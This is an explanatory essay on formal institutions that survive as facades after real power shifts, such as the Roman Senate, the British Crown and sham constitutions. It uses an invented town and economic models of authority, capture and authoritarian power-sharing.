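# Formal institutions kept as a facade after real power has moved elsewhere

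## How power can leave an office that stays in place

A facade institution is an office, assembly or constitution that keeps its form and legal powers while others make its decisions. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries after emperors had taken over the government. In Japan, the emperors kept their court and titles while military rulers, the shoguns, ran the country. Frankish kings reigned while a household official, the mayor of the palace, governed, until Charlemagne's family took the throne. These arrangements lasted for generations, though the people who held power could seemingly have abolished the old institutions.

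Formal power, which lawyers also call de jure power, is what an office may do under the law or the constitution. Effective power, or de facto power, is the ability to settle what happens, whatever the law provides. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) makes the same distinction within firms, between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. In its example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) applies the distinction to countries. Political institutions allocate de jure power, but no institution allocates de facto power, which groups have because of their wealth, weapons or ability to organise.

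A gap between formal and real power is normal. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, but this does not make the presidency an empty title. Some gaps are deliberate. A talk on Hegel from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law describes an ideal monarch who has given up all legislative and executive judgment and only says yes to other people's judgments, which puts them into force. An office is a facade when the gap covers its main business and the holder cannot close it by an ordinary act, such as calling for the papers and deciding differently. This is a matter of degree, and many real offices are near the line.

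### Abolished, weak, or empty from the start

When an institution is kept as a facade, there is usually no clear date on which it lost its power, as there is when a conqueror dissolves a parliament and removes its form and power together. Claus (2025), in *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, a study of how elected leaders hollow out democracies, argues that this is much of the facade's attraction. Because the Nazis kept to legal forms in 1933, the defenders of the Weimar Republic never had a single early moment of outrage to rally around.

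Being a facade is different from being weak. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) measure an institution's strength by how far it matters to outcomes, and they describe three kinds of weakness: insignificance, where people comply with rules that do not affect how they behave; non-compliance, where officials will not enforce the rules or cannot get society to cooperate; and instability, where the rules change unusually often. A council whose by-laws everyone ignores is weak. Residents may fully obey a facade council's by-laws and pay its fines on time, even though someone else now decides what the by-laws say. The two ideas overlap in the case of insignificance, because a council that approves whatever it receives has no effect of its own.

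Some constitutions were never applied. Law and Versteeg (2014), in *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism*, compare them to the fake villages that Potemkin, in the legend, built to impress the Russian empress. North Koreans have constitutional rights to free speech, assembly and association, as ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* (2014) points out, but there was no earlier period in which they exercised those rights. According to Claus, tyrannies sometimes fabricate a democratic front from the outset, but often they develop within democratic forms that were once real.

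An office that once had power is probably easier to restore than one that never did, because some people still know how to run it. That knowledge is lost as those people die. Tacitus wrote that by the last years of Augustus, practically no one had ever seen truly republican government. After two generations, the two kinds of office may be hard to tell apart.

Writers do not use the terms "facade" and "sham" consistently. Graber (2023), in *The Constitutional Theory of the Working Constitution*, gives China and the former Soviet Union as examples of facade constitutions, while another essay on the same law blog, Balkinization (2023), reports that critics called the Soviet constitution of 1936 a "sham", admirable on paper. A dictatorship's constitution is not always a facade. Law and Versteeg note that the first Soviet constitution openly committed the state to stripping rights from anyone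 who used them against the revolution. The 1936 constitution is hard to classify because it contained rights that the state never honoured but also provided for republics with working ministries and assemblies, whose important decisions the Communist Party made.

### Five routes in one town

Ostrey is an invented town whose charter gives nine councillors the power to set the local tax, sell town land, and appoint the clerk, the treasurer and the chief constable. They meet on the first Tuesday of the month in a hall with a public gallery, and each year they choose a mayor from among themselves. A builder wants to buy the town common, and Ada Pell, who owns a share in his firm, wants the council to sell it to him. On the night of the vote, a visitor with no local knowledge sits in the gallery. Each version of the story starts with the same healthy council and changes only one thing.

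One person may come to hold several existing offices. For example, a town's councillors might make Pell mayor after she handles a flood well. The next year they re-elect her and make her treasurer too, and the year after that she also becomes chair of the land committee. Every step is lawful, and all the offices already existed. But the treasurer could once refuse the mayor money, and the land committee could delay a sale, and those checks worked only because different people held the posts. A visitor still hears a treasurer's report, a committee recommendation and a mayor's summing-up in the proper order, but Pell now delivers all three.

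Rome is the standard example. Cassius Dio, writing about two centuries after Augustus, reported in *Roman History* 53.17 that the offices established by law still existed, except for the censorship, but that the emperor really directed affairs. Short terms of office did not prevent this. Augustus received his powers for ten years, then five, then five more, then ten at a time, and Cassius Dio noted that these renewals kept him sole ruler for life. Pell's one-year terms could be renewed repeatedly in the same way.

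Suppose instead that Pell holds no office but runs the residents' association, without whose endorsement nobody wins a seat in Ostrey. She tells no councillor how to vote, but they all need her next endorsement, and she can find jobs for their families or stop finding them. Past favours alone would not keep them loyal. Claus gives the example of Thomas Becket, who stood up to Henry II even though Henry had appointed him. The visitor may watch a real debate before the council approves the sale by seven votes to two. Three more people would have voted against it, making five, but they never got the endorsement they needed to win seats. The council keeps its legal powers, and Pell has every reason to want it to. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, two legal scholars whom Claus quotes, similarly argue that curbing a court takes away its powers, whereas packing it is more likely to let whoever packed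 it use those powers as a weapon.

Power can also move to whoever controls the information officeholders receive, even without control over offices or endorsements. The councillors have day jobs and sixty items on the agenda, so they rely on the clerk, an old friend of Pell's, who writes the briefings and drafts the motions. His paper on the common sets out three options, two of them plainly ruinous. The visitor sees the councillors ask questions, amend the wording and vote for the remaining option, but the clerk had already limited their choice by deciding which options to present.

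Aghion and Tirole worked out why sensible people put up with this. In their model a principal (here the council) has the right to decide, and an agent (the clerk) proposes. There are several possible projects, which look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would be very costly. The council learns the true payoffs with probability E and the clerk with probability e, and each of them finds more certainty more costly. A council that knows the payoffs picks its own favourite project, worth B. A council that does not know them accepts the clerk's favourite, which is worth αB to it on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of its own research, then, the council can expect

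EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The clerk's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the council learns which option it prefers and e is the probability that the clerk learns which option he prefers. With illustrative figures of 0.1 for E and 0.9 for e, the clerk decides 81 per cent of the time, the council decides 10 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 9 per cent. The council gets a benefit B from its own preferred option and, on average, a fraction α of B from the clerk's. If α is 0.6, rubber-stamping the clerk's proposals is the better policy, because it gives the council about 0.59B, compared with only 0.1B if it refuses every proposal it has not checked itself.

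Councillors check a clerk's proposals less carefully when they are overloaded or rushed, and when there are several of them, since each of nine councillors gets only part of the benefit of a careful check. Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in this, because a clerk whose proposals usually pass works harder on them. In their model the council overrules the clerk whenever it knows enough to disagree, so this is the mildest way for an office to lose power as long as the councillors can find things out for themselves. If every file, expert and letter reaches them through the clerk, E, the probability that they know enough to judge a proposal themselves, is close to zero, and the right to overrule him gives them very little control.

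In the next version of the example, Ostrey has an Improvement Society. The councillors, the clerk and the chief constable all belong to it, and within it the constable outranks the mayor. The Society makes the real decisions on Monday, and the council votes on them on Tuesday. A visitor who sees only the council's quick nine-to-nothing vote might think the town unusually harmonious. If the two decisions ever differ, the constable will act on the Society's.

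Claus calls such a structure a shadow system. His account of how it takes hold starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that every legal system depends on a shared understanding among officials about what counts as law. Claus reads that understanding as a set of predictions, in which each official follows the rules because he expects the others to. If officials come to expect each other to follow the Society instead, a councillor who votes his own mind goes against what the others expect, even if none of them believes in the Society. Claus thinks a single leader usually brings these expectations together through favours and fear, although he allows that an existing party can supply a ready-made staff.

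Finally, Pell may leave the council alone and hold power by owning the mill. The mill pays two-thirds of the local tax and, since a bad winter, the constables' wages as well. When the council votes six to three against selling the common, a visitor sees a lively assembly defeat the richest person in town. Then the mill's tax payment comes late, the builder starts work anyway, and no constable goes to stop him. By the following year the councillors have learned to vote for what will happen in any case, and the meetings look calm again. Cassius Dio explained Augustus's hold on Rome in a similar way, by his control of the funds and his command of the soldiers.

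Acemoglu and Robinson have a model of this contest too. An elite and the citizens each try to gain power, and the two totals are

elite: φ_E × (what the elite spends)

citizens: φ_C × (what the citizens spend) + ω + η

where each φ measures how effective the spending is, ω is a random term for how well the citizens happen to organise, and η is the advantage that they have by law in a democracy, which is zero otherwise. The side with the larger total sets the economic rules and chooses the next political regime. Formal power is one term in a sum, and the other side can outspend it. The elite have the stronger motive, being few, with each of them gaining a lot from cheap labour. So when reform gives the citizens an η they did not have before, the elite may invest more in response, and under some conditions they cancel the effect of the reform on economic institutions completely. The example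 in the paper is the American South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained the vote and landowners still kept a plantation system of repressed labour, by means that included disenfranchisement and lynching. There is a limit, though. Once democratic institutions are strong enough, the equilibrium changes and democracy may become permanent, so formal power counts for something even in a theory about how people get round it.

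Real rulers combine the routes. Augustus held the offices and controlled the army, and the Soviet Communist Party controlled appointments and gave orders through its own ranks. But each route leaves the council in a different condition if Pell disappears. Councillors who depended on a friendly clerk need only a better briefing. If the Improvement Society dissolves, the nine councillors still have all their legal powers but nobody to instruct them. If Pell was mayor and treasurer for years, no one else in Ostrey knows how to run the treasury.

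### Three cases and four views

Augustus won the last of the Roman Republic's civil wars and governed through republican offices and powers until his death in AD 14. The Senate and the yearly magistrates stayed in place. Historians disagree about whether his offices limited him at all.

The British monarch still holds prerogatives, legal powers that belong to the Crown without an Act of Parliament, but uses them on the advice of ministers who have the support of an elected Parliament. The power moved slowly and openly, and Claus considers the result a gain for democracy.

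The Soviet Union was formally a federation of union republics, each with its own government and a constitutional right to secede, but the Communist Party ruled it from Moscow. In 1990 and 1991 the governments of the fifteen republics began to use their formal powers in earnest, and the Union broke up along the borders between them.

There are four competing explanations for institutions that remain after their power has moved elsewhere. The first is that the old institution only hides the new ruler. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist, thought that old institutions help the new rulers, chiefly by winning them loyalty. The jurist A.V. Dicey thought that nothing was hidden in Britain, where officials openly follow conventions, rules of political conduct that they treat as binding although no court enforces them. The fourth explanation is that an unused institution is dormant and people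 can revive it.

The disagreement between these views is partly factual. It depends on whether the formal institution stops the new holder of power from doing things he would otherwise do, whether it helps him and he would give something up to keep it, and whether somebody else can revive it, perhaps against him. These facts may be hard to establish, since the visitor to Ostrey could sit through all of those meetings and still believe that the council ran the town.

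## The view that old forms are only a screen

The simplest explanation for the calm meetings in Ostrey is that the council has stopped mattering. Orders take effect only when people carry them out, which they do for wages, out of fear, or because their next job depends on it. Whoever controls the police, the payroll and the appointments can therefore get what he wants with or without the council. If he abolished it, the common would still go to the same builder at the same price.

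On this view, the survival of the old institution is easy to explain. Abolishing it would cause trouble, keeping it costs little, and some people will go on believing in it. The historian Ronald Syme saw Augustus's restored Republic in much this way, as did the critics who called the Soviet constitution of 1936 a sham. Busingye Kabumba, who teaches constitutional law in Kampala, has made the same charge against Uganda's constitution of 1995, calling it "an elaborate farce" that the president uses to hold on to power, as I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012) reports.

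In its strict version, the view is that the old forms change nothing, while a looser version allows that they may change appearances and some details, but not who gets his way on the things he cares about. If the screen deceives people who would otherwise resist, it is useful to the ruler, so a defender of the strict version has to say that most people already know who is in charge, or that they could do nothing about it if they knew.

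### Two classifications of constitutions

In the 1950s Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer and political scientist who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, classified constitutions by how closely the exercise of power matched the written rules. *Constitutional Culture in the Netherlands* (Adams and van der Schyff, 2017) summarises his three categories. A constitution is "normative" when the people in power faithfully observe it, and Loewenstein compared it to a tailor-made suit. It is "nominal" when practice does not yet match the text, like a suit that does not fit. It is "semantic" when the text means nothing in practice, as under a military junta.

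Loewenstein also held that adopting a constitution is not enough to make it work, because it needs a national climate in which people will live up to it. A defender of the screen view can accept all of that, but the nominal category is harder to accept because it allows that a country may grow into a text its rulers now ignore. A nominal constitution and a semantic one could look identical in any given year.

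In 1962 the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori distinguished constitutions by whether they protect people against their rulers. A proper constitution does. A nominal constitution openly describes unlimited power, so it is accurate but gives citizens no protection. A facade constitution contains the usual guarantees of liberty, but the rulers disregard them. Loewenstein uses "nominal" for a good constitution not yet followed in practice, which is nearly the opposite of Sartori's meaning. The first Soviet constitution, with its open threat to strip people of their rights, was closer to Sartori's nominal type than to his facade type.

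### Why a legal advantage can change nothing

These categories describe a gap between law and power but do not explain why it would persist when reformers change the law. In a simplified version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model of a contest between an elite and the citizens, the elite can exactly cancel a legal reform by spending more on bribes, party machines or armed men.

Suppose that five landowners each stand to gain R if they, and not the citizens, decide the rules on farm labour. Their total spending is S. The citizens have a formal advantage d, such as the vote, and their strength on the day also depends on luck. F(S − d) is the probability that the landowners win, which rises with their lead, S − d. Each landowner chooses his own spending to maximise

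R·F(S − d) − own spending.

He stops when one more pound brings him exactly one pound of expected gain. If f is the amount by which one more unit of lead raises the chance of winning, the condition is

R·f(S − d) = 1.

This condition depends on spending S and the formal advantage d only through their difference, S − d. If R stays the same, the landowners stop at the same lead, so when reformers raise d by 5, the landowners raise S by 5.

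Suppose R is £40,000, or 40 in thousands of pounds, and luck adds between −20 and +20 to the citizens' strength, with the probability highest at zero and falling in a straight line to nothing at either end. For a lead x between 0 and 20, f(x) is then (20 − x)/400, and the landowners' chance of winning is 1 − (20 − x)²/800. At a lead of 5, another £1,000 raises that chance by about 3.75 percentage points, which is worth £1,500 to each landowner, so he keeps spending. At a lead of 15, it is worth only £500. He stops at a lead of 10, where the gain equals the cost.

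| Situation | Formal advantage d | Total spending S | Each landowner pays | Landowners' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 0 | 10 | 2 | 87.5% |
| After the reform, if nobody reacted | 5 | 10 | 2 | 71.9% |
| After the reform, once they react | 5 | 15 | 3 | 87.5% |

The farm workers do not spend anything, because each of them gains too little from winning. An extra thousand pounds raises the chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points, so only someone with at least 20 thousand pounds at stake would pay it. A worker hoping for a slightly higher wage has far less at stake. Acemoglu and Robinson prove more generally that if the citizens outnumber the elite by enough, only the elite spend.

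The landowners' response cancels the citizens' advantage exactly only if several assumptions hold. The landowners' money must be as effective after the reform as before. If new policing of elections cut the influence each pound bought to 80 per cent of its former level, their chance would settle at about 80 per cent instead of 87.5. Each extra pound must also cost them the same to raise as the one before, since rising costs would make them stop short of a full response. The citizens' advantage must simply add to their strength without changing the pattern of luck. Finally, the landowners must find it worthwhile to spend something both before and after the reform.

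That last condition fails if the formal advantage is large enough. With d at 30, a landowner acting alone would have to spend 40 to reach the usual lead, for an expected return of 35. If he expects the others to give up, he gives up too, and the citizens win every time. But if all five expect each other to keep paying 8 apiece, paying is still worthwhile for each. Acemoglu and Robinson reach the same conclusion in the full model, where a democracy's survival may depend on what people expect.

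In the full model, the winners also choose next year's political regime, and this makes a moderate reform backfire. In the example, the vote costs each landowner an extra thousand pounds a year. Abolishing the vote would save him that money, so winning is now worth nearly 41 to him. He therefore spends a little more, and his side's chance of winning rises to about 88 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider countries where overthrowing a democracy is harder than bending its policies. They find that democracy can survive there for long periods while the labour rules favour the elite even more often than they would without democracy. They call this captured democracy, and it is probably the closest thing in economic theory to a facade institution.

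Several historical cases fit the pattern fairly well. In the nineteenth century Colombia had eight constitutions, Peru nine and Bolivia eleven, but farm labour in much of Latin America changed little after colonial rule ended, according to an earlier working paper by Acemoglu and Robinson. When slavery ended on the sugar plantations of the British Caribbean and Mauritius, the planters brought in cheap indentured labourers from India. In the American South, more effective reforms came almost a hundred years after the Civil War. However, these examples were chosen to illustrate a theory, and Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that statistical studies disagree. Some find that political institutions affect economic outcomes, while others find no systematic difference between democracies and dictatorships.

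Even if the model is right, it supports only the loose version of the screen view. The landowners win as often as before, but the vote forces them to spend more to do so. Citizens in a captured democracy also get the public goods they prefer, which is why, in the model, they keep democracy. The model also allows for reforms that work. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the American South with England after 1688, where Parliament gained power at the Crown's expense. The old trading monopolies ended too, so the people who might have reversed the change had lost much of their income from the old order.

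### Counting broken promises

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how often constitutions are empty. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt describe the method in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* (2023). Law and Versteeg read 729 constitutions that 188 countries had adopted between 1946 and 2010, looking for fifteen rights, including fair trial, free expression, health and education. For each of these rights in a country's constitution, they scored the country from zero to one on how well it protected that right in practice. They then divided the total by the number of those rights in the constitution, so a country that lists ten and earns four points scores 0.4.

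Because of that last rule, a government that promises almost nothing can score fairly well however it behaves. States with long lists of rights and little respect for them scored worst. Sudan came last, followed closely by Zimbabwe, while Uganda, despite Kabumba's complaints, was not among the worst twenty-five. Versteeg said in an interview with the University of Virginia that 12.3 per cent of the countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban. The share is 22.9 per cent for fair trials and 26.7 per cent for freedom of expression. Law and Versteeg also found that people in some countries with old constitutions, such as the United States and Norway, enjoy rights that the text does not mention. Apparently a written right is neither sufficient nor necessary for the practice.

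Gutmann and colleagues covered a longer period, 1900 to 2020, and 175 countries. They took the constitutional texts from one project and data on government practice from another, V-Dem, which collects the judgements of more than 3,500 country experts. For each of fourteen rules, a country gets 1 if its constitution contains the rule and the government respects it, 0 if the constitution contains it and the government does not respect it, and 0.5 if the rule is absent. A government counts as respecting a rule if it gets one of the top two grades on a scale that usually has five points. For freedom of assembly, for example, it must generally allow peaceful meetings and only rarely forbid one arbitrarily.

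Compliance rose over the 120 years, mostly around 1990, as the Cold War ended. Democracies comply much more than dictatorships, and military dictatorships comply least. In the 1950s Costa Rica had the highest score and communist Hungary the lowest. Compliance correlates more weakly with income per head (0.26) than with democracy (0.72). These findings fit the screen view fairly well, since governments keep their written promises where voters can remove them, and compliance changes when power changes hands.

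One result fits this view less well. Countries comply more with their constitutions when those constitutions allow someone to dismiss the head of state or government for breaking the rules, even when Gutmann and colleagues compare each country with itself over time. Requiring officials to swear an oath to the constitution has no detectable effect. Formal rules seem able to restrain a ruler if breaking them has serious consequences for him. But the rulers who accept a dismissal clause may be those who already mean to obey or are too weak to refuse, and Gutmann and colleagues say the question needs a stronger research design.

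A formal right could also do harm, which would count against the strict version of the view as much as doing good would. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that a long list of rights gives a government excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes. Their evidence includes a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile and cross-country data from 1946 to 2018. The broad trends do not clearly support this argument. The average constitution went from 20 rights to 42 between 1946 and 2016, as Summary, Judgment's *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection* reports, while human rights records gradually improved. Gutmann and colleagues also find hardly any correlation between the number of promises and compliance. The trends do not refute Chilton and Versteeg, though, because practice might have improved faster with shorter lists.

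### What the counts leave out

A broken promise about rights is different from an office that has lost its power. The people of Ostrey could speak freely, hold meetings, own property and get fair trials while Ada Pell decided everything that came before the council. The town would score almost perfectly on a list of fourteen rights. Conversely, a parliament that really governs can let its police beat prisoners. Neither set of researchers asked who settles the decisions that the constitution assigns to a cabinet or an assembly. A ruler can lawfully collect the offices one by one, or instruct officials through his party, without breaking any of the rules they counted.

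The data on judicial independence come closest to measuring whether an office is a facade. V-Dem's experts estimate how often judges' decisions in important cases merely reflect what the government wants, regardless of the judges' sincere view of the law. Gutmann and colleagues count a country as compliant only if the answer is "seldom" or better for both the highest court and the lower courts. A similar question about cabinets and assemblies would directly measure facade offices. Without one, the figures show only that governments often ignore their constitutions. This makes the screen view more plausible in general, but it is not evidence about any particular senate or crown.

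The coders may also misjudge practice. V-Dem separately asks experts how far each government respects its constitution as a whole, and on this indicator China now scores higher than the United States, which Gutmann and colleagues find difficult to justify. Some experts also graded countries before they were independent, such as Algeria before 1962. Gutmann and colleagues base their main scores on narrower questions instead, which should be more reliable, but the answers still come from V-Dem's experts. An expert may be misled by an orderly facade, or may mark down everything about a regime with a bad reputation, and these errors push the scores in opposite directions.

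Poverty can also look like bad faith. Law and Versteeg had to use life expectancy and literacy to judge whether governments honoured the rights to health and education. Niger's constitution guarantees both rights, and ConstitutionNet calls such constitutions shams, noting that Niger ranked last of 182 countries on the Human Development Index. But a government with no money for schools may be sincere about the right to education. Loewenstein would call its constitution nominal, and a score cannot distinguish that from deliberate fraud.

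### What would count against the view

If old forms are only a screen, the person with real power would never give up anything he wants because of them. He may wait for a vote or let someone else preside, but only when he loses little by it. The view would be weaker if a ruler repeatedly accepted a worse army commander, a smaller budget or a delayed law because the old rules required it, even though he could safely have ignored them.

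The view also implies that a powerless institution will recover only after someone has gained force, money or appointments from another source. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens outside a democracy win power when they happen to organise well enough, and the legal advantage comes afterwards. Suppose that in Ostrey the mill closes, the constables need a new paymaster, and the council then stops the builder. The screen view would predict that sequence. But if the mill is still paying the constables when the council votes to stop the builder, and they stop him because the council told them to, then the vote itself moved them and the view is wrong about Ostrey.

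The order of events matters because a defender can always save the view by stretching the word "force". If the constables' readiness to obey the council counts as force, then every revival has force behind it and the claim is true by definition. For the claim to be testable, "force" has to mean something that exists apart from the old institution, such as wages, weapons or control over jobs. Historians would then need to show that these had already changed hands before the council, or the senate, began to act independently.

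## The view that old forms do work for the new rulers

Walter Bagehot agreed that the oldest and grandest parts of the British constitution did little of the governing, but he thought the government could not manage without them. In *The English Constitution* (1867) he argued that every successful government has to win people's loyalty before it can use that loyalty to rule. He called the parts that win loyalty "dignified" and the parts that govern "efficient". The dignified parts, he wrote, "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient part.

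The efficient part worked through the cabinet, a committee that Parliament in effect chose from its own members to run the executive. Bagehot thought the constitution's real merit was that the cabinet joined lawmakers and executive almost completely, though the books of his day praised it for keeping them apart. He called this union its "efficient secret". He believed that most people took the ceremonial exterior for the constitution itself, and that this let party politicians govern with the help of people's loyalty to the Crown.

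Bagehot doubted that one institution would often be good at both winning obedience and governing. In his view, people revere theatre, mystery and great age, but few feel anything for good administration. Even the cleverest people rely on habit, because nobody can decide everything afresh each day. An old institution therefore already has the obedience that a new one would have to earn. But an institution that suited an earlier age is unlikely to be the best one to govern the present. He said the English had stumbled on a solution, in which a modern institution governed behind an ancient one.

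If Bagehot was right, a new ruler cannot easily replace an old form with one of his own. He thought many countries could copy the cabinet, but only those with a similar history could have the ceremonial exterior. A politician who abolished the Crown and invented a new ceremony would have to earn loyalty from nothing. This is a better reason to keep the old institution than the one given in the screen view, that abolishing it would be a nuisance.

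Bagehot's evidence was thin, and some of it was snobbery. He told doubtful readers to try an intellectual argument on their housemaid or footman. In the second edition (1873) he made a more useful observation about voters before 1867, many of whom were small shopkeepers. They were all-powerful in theory, but in practice they chose between two rich candidates and left the policy to the winner. Their class paid income tax, local rates and the duties on tea, sugar, tobacco, malt and spirits, and Bagehot thought it the only class the tax system treated badly. He attributed this to their deference to rank and wealth. But it may be enough of an explanation that both candidates were rich, just as voters in Ostrey can choose only among people Ada Pell has endorsed.

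### A monarch whom nobody mistakes for the government

Most people in Britain now know that the monarch does not govern, so a modern defence of Bagehot's view cannot depend on the public believing otherwise. Barber (2024), in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, considers five things that a leader might provide: skill, a decision when others are deadlocked, the value of having been fairly chosen, an example of what the group stands for, and someone to blame. Hereditary monarchs are no more likely than other people to have the skill. Deadlocks that need a decision but not a good one are very rare. Selection by birth counts against the monarch in a democracy, and using the monarch as a scapegoat would be cruel and end in the monarch's removal.

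Barber thinks the best case for monarchy is that people who disagree about politics can all identify with the same person. A monarch who speaks warmly about protecting nature may please environmentalists, farmers, ramblers and people who want to keep hunting, each of whom hears a different message. A prime minister can't easily do the same, because she wins office by taking sides. This works even if nobody believes the monarch is in charge. People know that others write the speeches and stage the appearances, and they go along with it.

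Barber thinks the arrangement is fragile because people may stop going along with it. If a monarch divides the country, people begin to look hard at the hereditary principle, and the old feeling is unlikely to return. He therefore expects constitutional monarchy to give way eventually to some other form of leadership. He also separates an institution's purpose from the cause of its survival. The Crown may help a government today even if it survived for different reasons, so Barber's argument supports Bagehot's account of what a monarch can do but does not settle why the monarchy survived.

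### Why a dictator bothers with a constitution

Many dictators have constitutions too recent for people to follow out of centuries of habit. Ginsburg and Simpser (2014), in the introduction to *Constitutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, retell a Soviet joke about a diner who orders one dish after another, learns that the restaurant has none of them, and complains that he thought he was reading a menu, not a constitution. The usual explanation is that such documents make the regime look legitimate. Ginsburg objects in *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* that this does not explain how an obvious sham could win anyone's loyalty, or why Syria's government bothered to pass a new constitution in 2012.

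Ginsburg and Simpser distinguish four functions of a constitution. It can be an operating manual that describes how the parts of government should work and deal with each other, a billboard that advertises a policy or position, a blueprint that directs attention to future goals, or window dressing that hides what is going on. The screen view recognises only window dressing. The operating manual probably matters most to a ruler, because the people at the top have to coordinate with each other and control their subordinates. Written rules help them do both, even if none of them thinks the rules are just.

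One clause can have several functions. In 2005 Hosni Mubarak, under American pressure to liberalise, changed Egypt's rules for presidential elections. To nominate a candidate, a party had to be five years old and hold 5 per cent of the seats in each house of parliament. Only Mubarak's party met these conditions, although other legal parties were allowed to nominate candidates for the first election. Officials could follow the rules exactly and keep him in office, so the clause was both a working manual and window dressing. Mexico's constitution of 1917 promised land, education and labour rights, and Ginsburg says that an observer in 1930 might have called it a sham. Over the following decades the government redistributed much of the farmland, and the constitution influenced that policy.

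Frankenberg (2018), in *Authoritarian Constitutionalism*, rejects the charge of sham altogether. He thinks it mistakenly reduces a constitution to rights and the courts that enforce them, as the compliance scores also do. He also thinks it wrongly assumes that liberal constitutions describe power accurately, although they barely address private power, such as that of a mill owner who pays most of a town's taxes. Frankenberg places liberal and authoritarian constitutions on one continuum, and *Comparative authoritarian law* also finds that regimes and their legal practices increasingly form a continuum. This is a good reason to ask the same questions about every constitution, but a gap in the American constitution is not evidence that the Soviet one had any effect.

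### How a council can make a promise believable

A dictator needs generals, party bosses and financiers, and he has to promise them a share of power and profits. They have reason to doubt his promise, because no court above him can enforce it. Jennifer Gandhi's *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008) argues that legislatures and parties help dictators bargain with people whose cooperation they need. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, doubts that a legislature or court can restrain a dictator directly, since its members will serve whoever appoints them. Her solution is a party that controls appointments. If the ruler gives up the right to choose officials personally, ambitious people can expect to rise through the party and have less reason to plot against him.

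In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) argue that secrecy in dictatorships often keeps allies from seeing whether the ruler is cheating them. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils give allies a way to check, but this works only if the allies could credibly rebel.

Some invented figures from Ostrey show how the two conditions combine. Pell has promised the builder and the chief constable a share of the profits from town land, and she could secretly keep £10,000 of it. If they notice, they will try to drive her out, which would cost her £100,000 if they succeeded. Let m be the chance that they notice and p the chance that they then succeed. If she cares only about money, she keeps her promise when

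m × p × £100,000 > £10,000.

| Situation | m | p | Expected loss from cheating | Does Pell keep her promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the land accounts secret | 0.2 | 0.3 | £6,000 | No |
| The land committee reads them every month | 0.9 | 0.3 | £27,000 | Yes |
| The committee still reads them, but the constables now side with Pell | 0.9 | 0.05 | £4,500 | No |

The committee cannot make Pell pay, and her allies are equally strong in the first two rows, so it changes her behaviour only by letting them see the accounts. She may welcome it, because allies who expect her to cheat have little reason to help her, and allies who can't see the accounts may mistake a poor year for theft. In the last row she cheats anyway, though a visitor would see the same committee meeting as in the second row.

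Not every council gives a ruler's allies this protection. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other powerful people access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and leaves him less control over power and resources. A cabinet seat with a budget might do this, but a parliament that meets twice a year just to approve his decisions would not. Sharing power can make a ruler's promises more believable, but Paine points out that it can also make him less safe, because an ally with real resources is a more dangerous rival. Paine gives the example of land, which monarchs in China and the Middle East were better than some of their contemporaries at keeping out of hereditary private control.

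### Whether the institution explains anything

*Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2012) tested whether these institutions affected how likely dictatorships in 108 countries were to become democracies or give way to other dictatorships between 1946 and 2002. Regimes with legislatures were less likely to give way to another dictatorship. That fits the argument about allies, who are best placed to replace one dictatorship with another. Regimes with parties, however, were more likely to become democracies. Whether this counts as a failure for the rulers depends on what happened to them afterwards. A party may help its leaders keep winning office in free elections, so that they lose less by allowing such elections.

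Pepinsky (2014), in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, argues that findings about dictators' institutions may explain much less than they seem to. Rulers choose institutions that suit their existing strength and aims, so the institutions may be "epiphenomenal", a by-product of deeper political and economic conflicts. If only very secure rulers dared to open legislatures, for example, legislatures would be associated with long rule even if they did nothing to prolong it. After reviewing three prominent books on dominant parties, Pepinsky concludes that nobody can study such institutions apart from the struggles over policy and redistribution that drive these regimes.

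The 2012 study did try to allow for institutions and survival influencing each other, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why rulers adopt legislatures, which a sceptic can dispute. A better reply to Pepinsky is that a ruler who selects a legislature because it suits him presumably expects it to do something. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, which makes the drugs' effect hard to measure but does not show that they are useless. Pepinsky's argument is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how many years a legislature adds to a dictatorship, but a weaker reason to think that legislatures do nothing. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in a review of research on power sharing under dictatorship, still call the study of institutions fundamental.

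The objection is also weaker for inherited institutions. Augustus kept the Senate but did not design it, and its membership and customs had developed over centuries without regard to his needs. If an inherited body obstructs a ruler, historians can check whether he tolerates it.

### What the ruler should be willing to pay

If old forms are useful to the person with real power, he will give up something he values to maintain them, and he will lose support when he breaks them. Augustus's refusal of the dictatorship could be an example of such a sacrifice, if the office would have been worth something to him.

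Xi Jinping's removal of his term limit in 2018 is a more doubtful case. He could perhaps have ignored the limit, but he had the National People's Congress amend the constitution. Frankenberg reports that nearly all of its roughly 3,000 members approved. The episode shows that Xi wanted to follow the correct procedure, but he probably gave up little by doing so because the vote was so safe, and a defender of the screen view could easily accept it.

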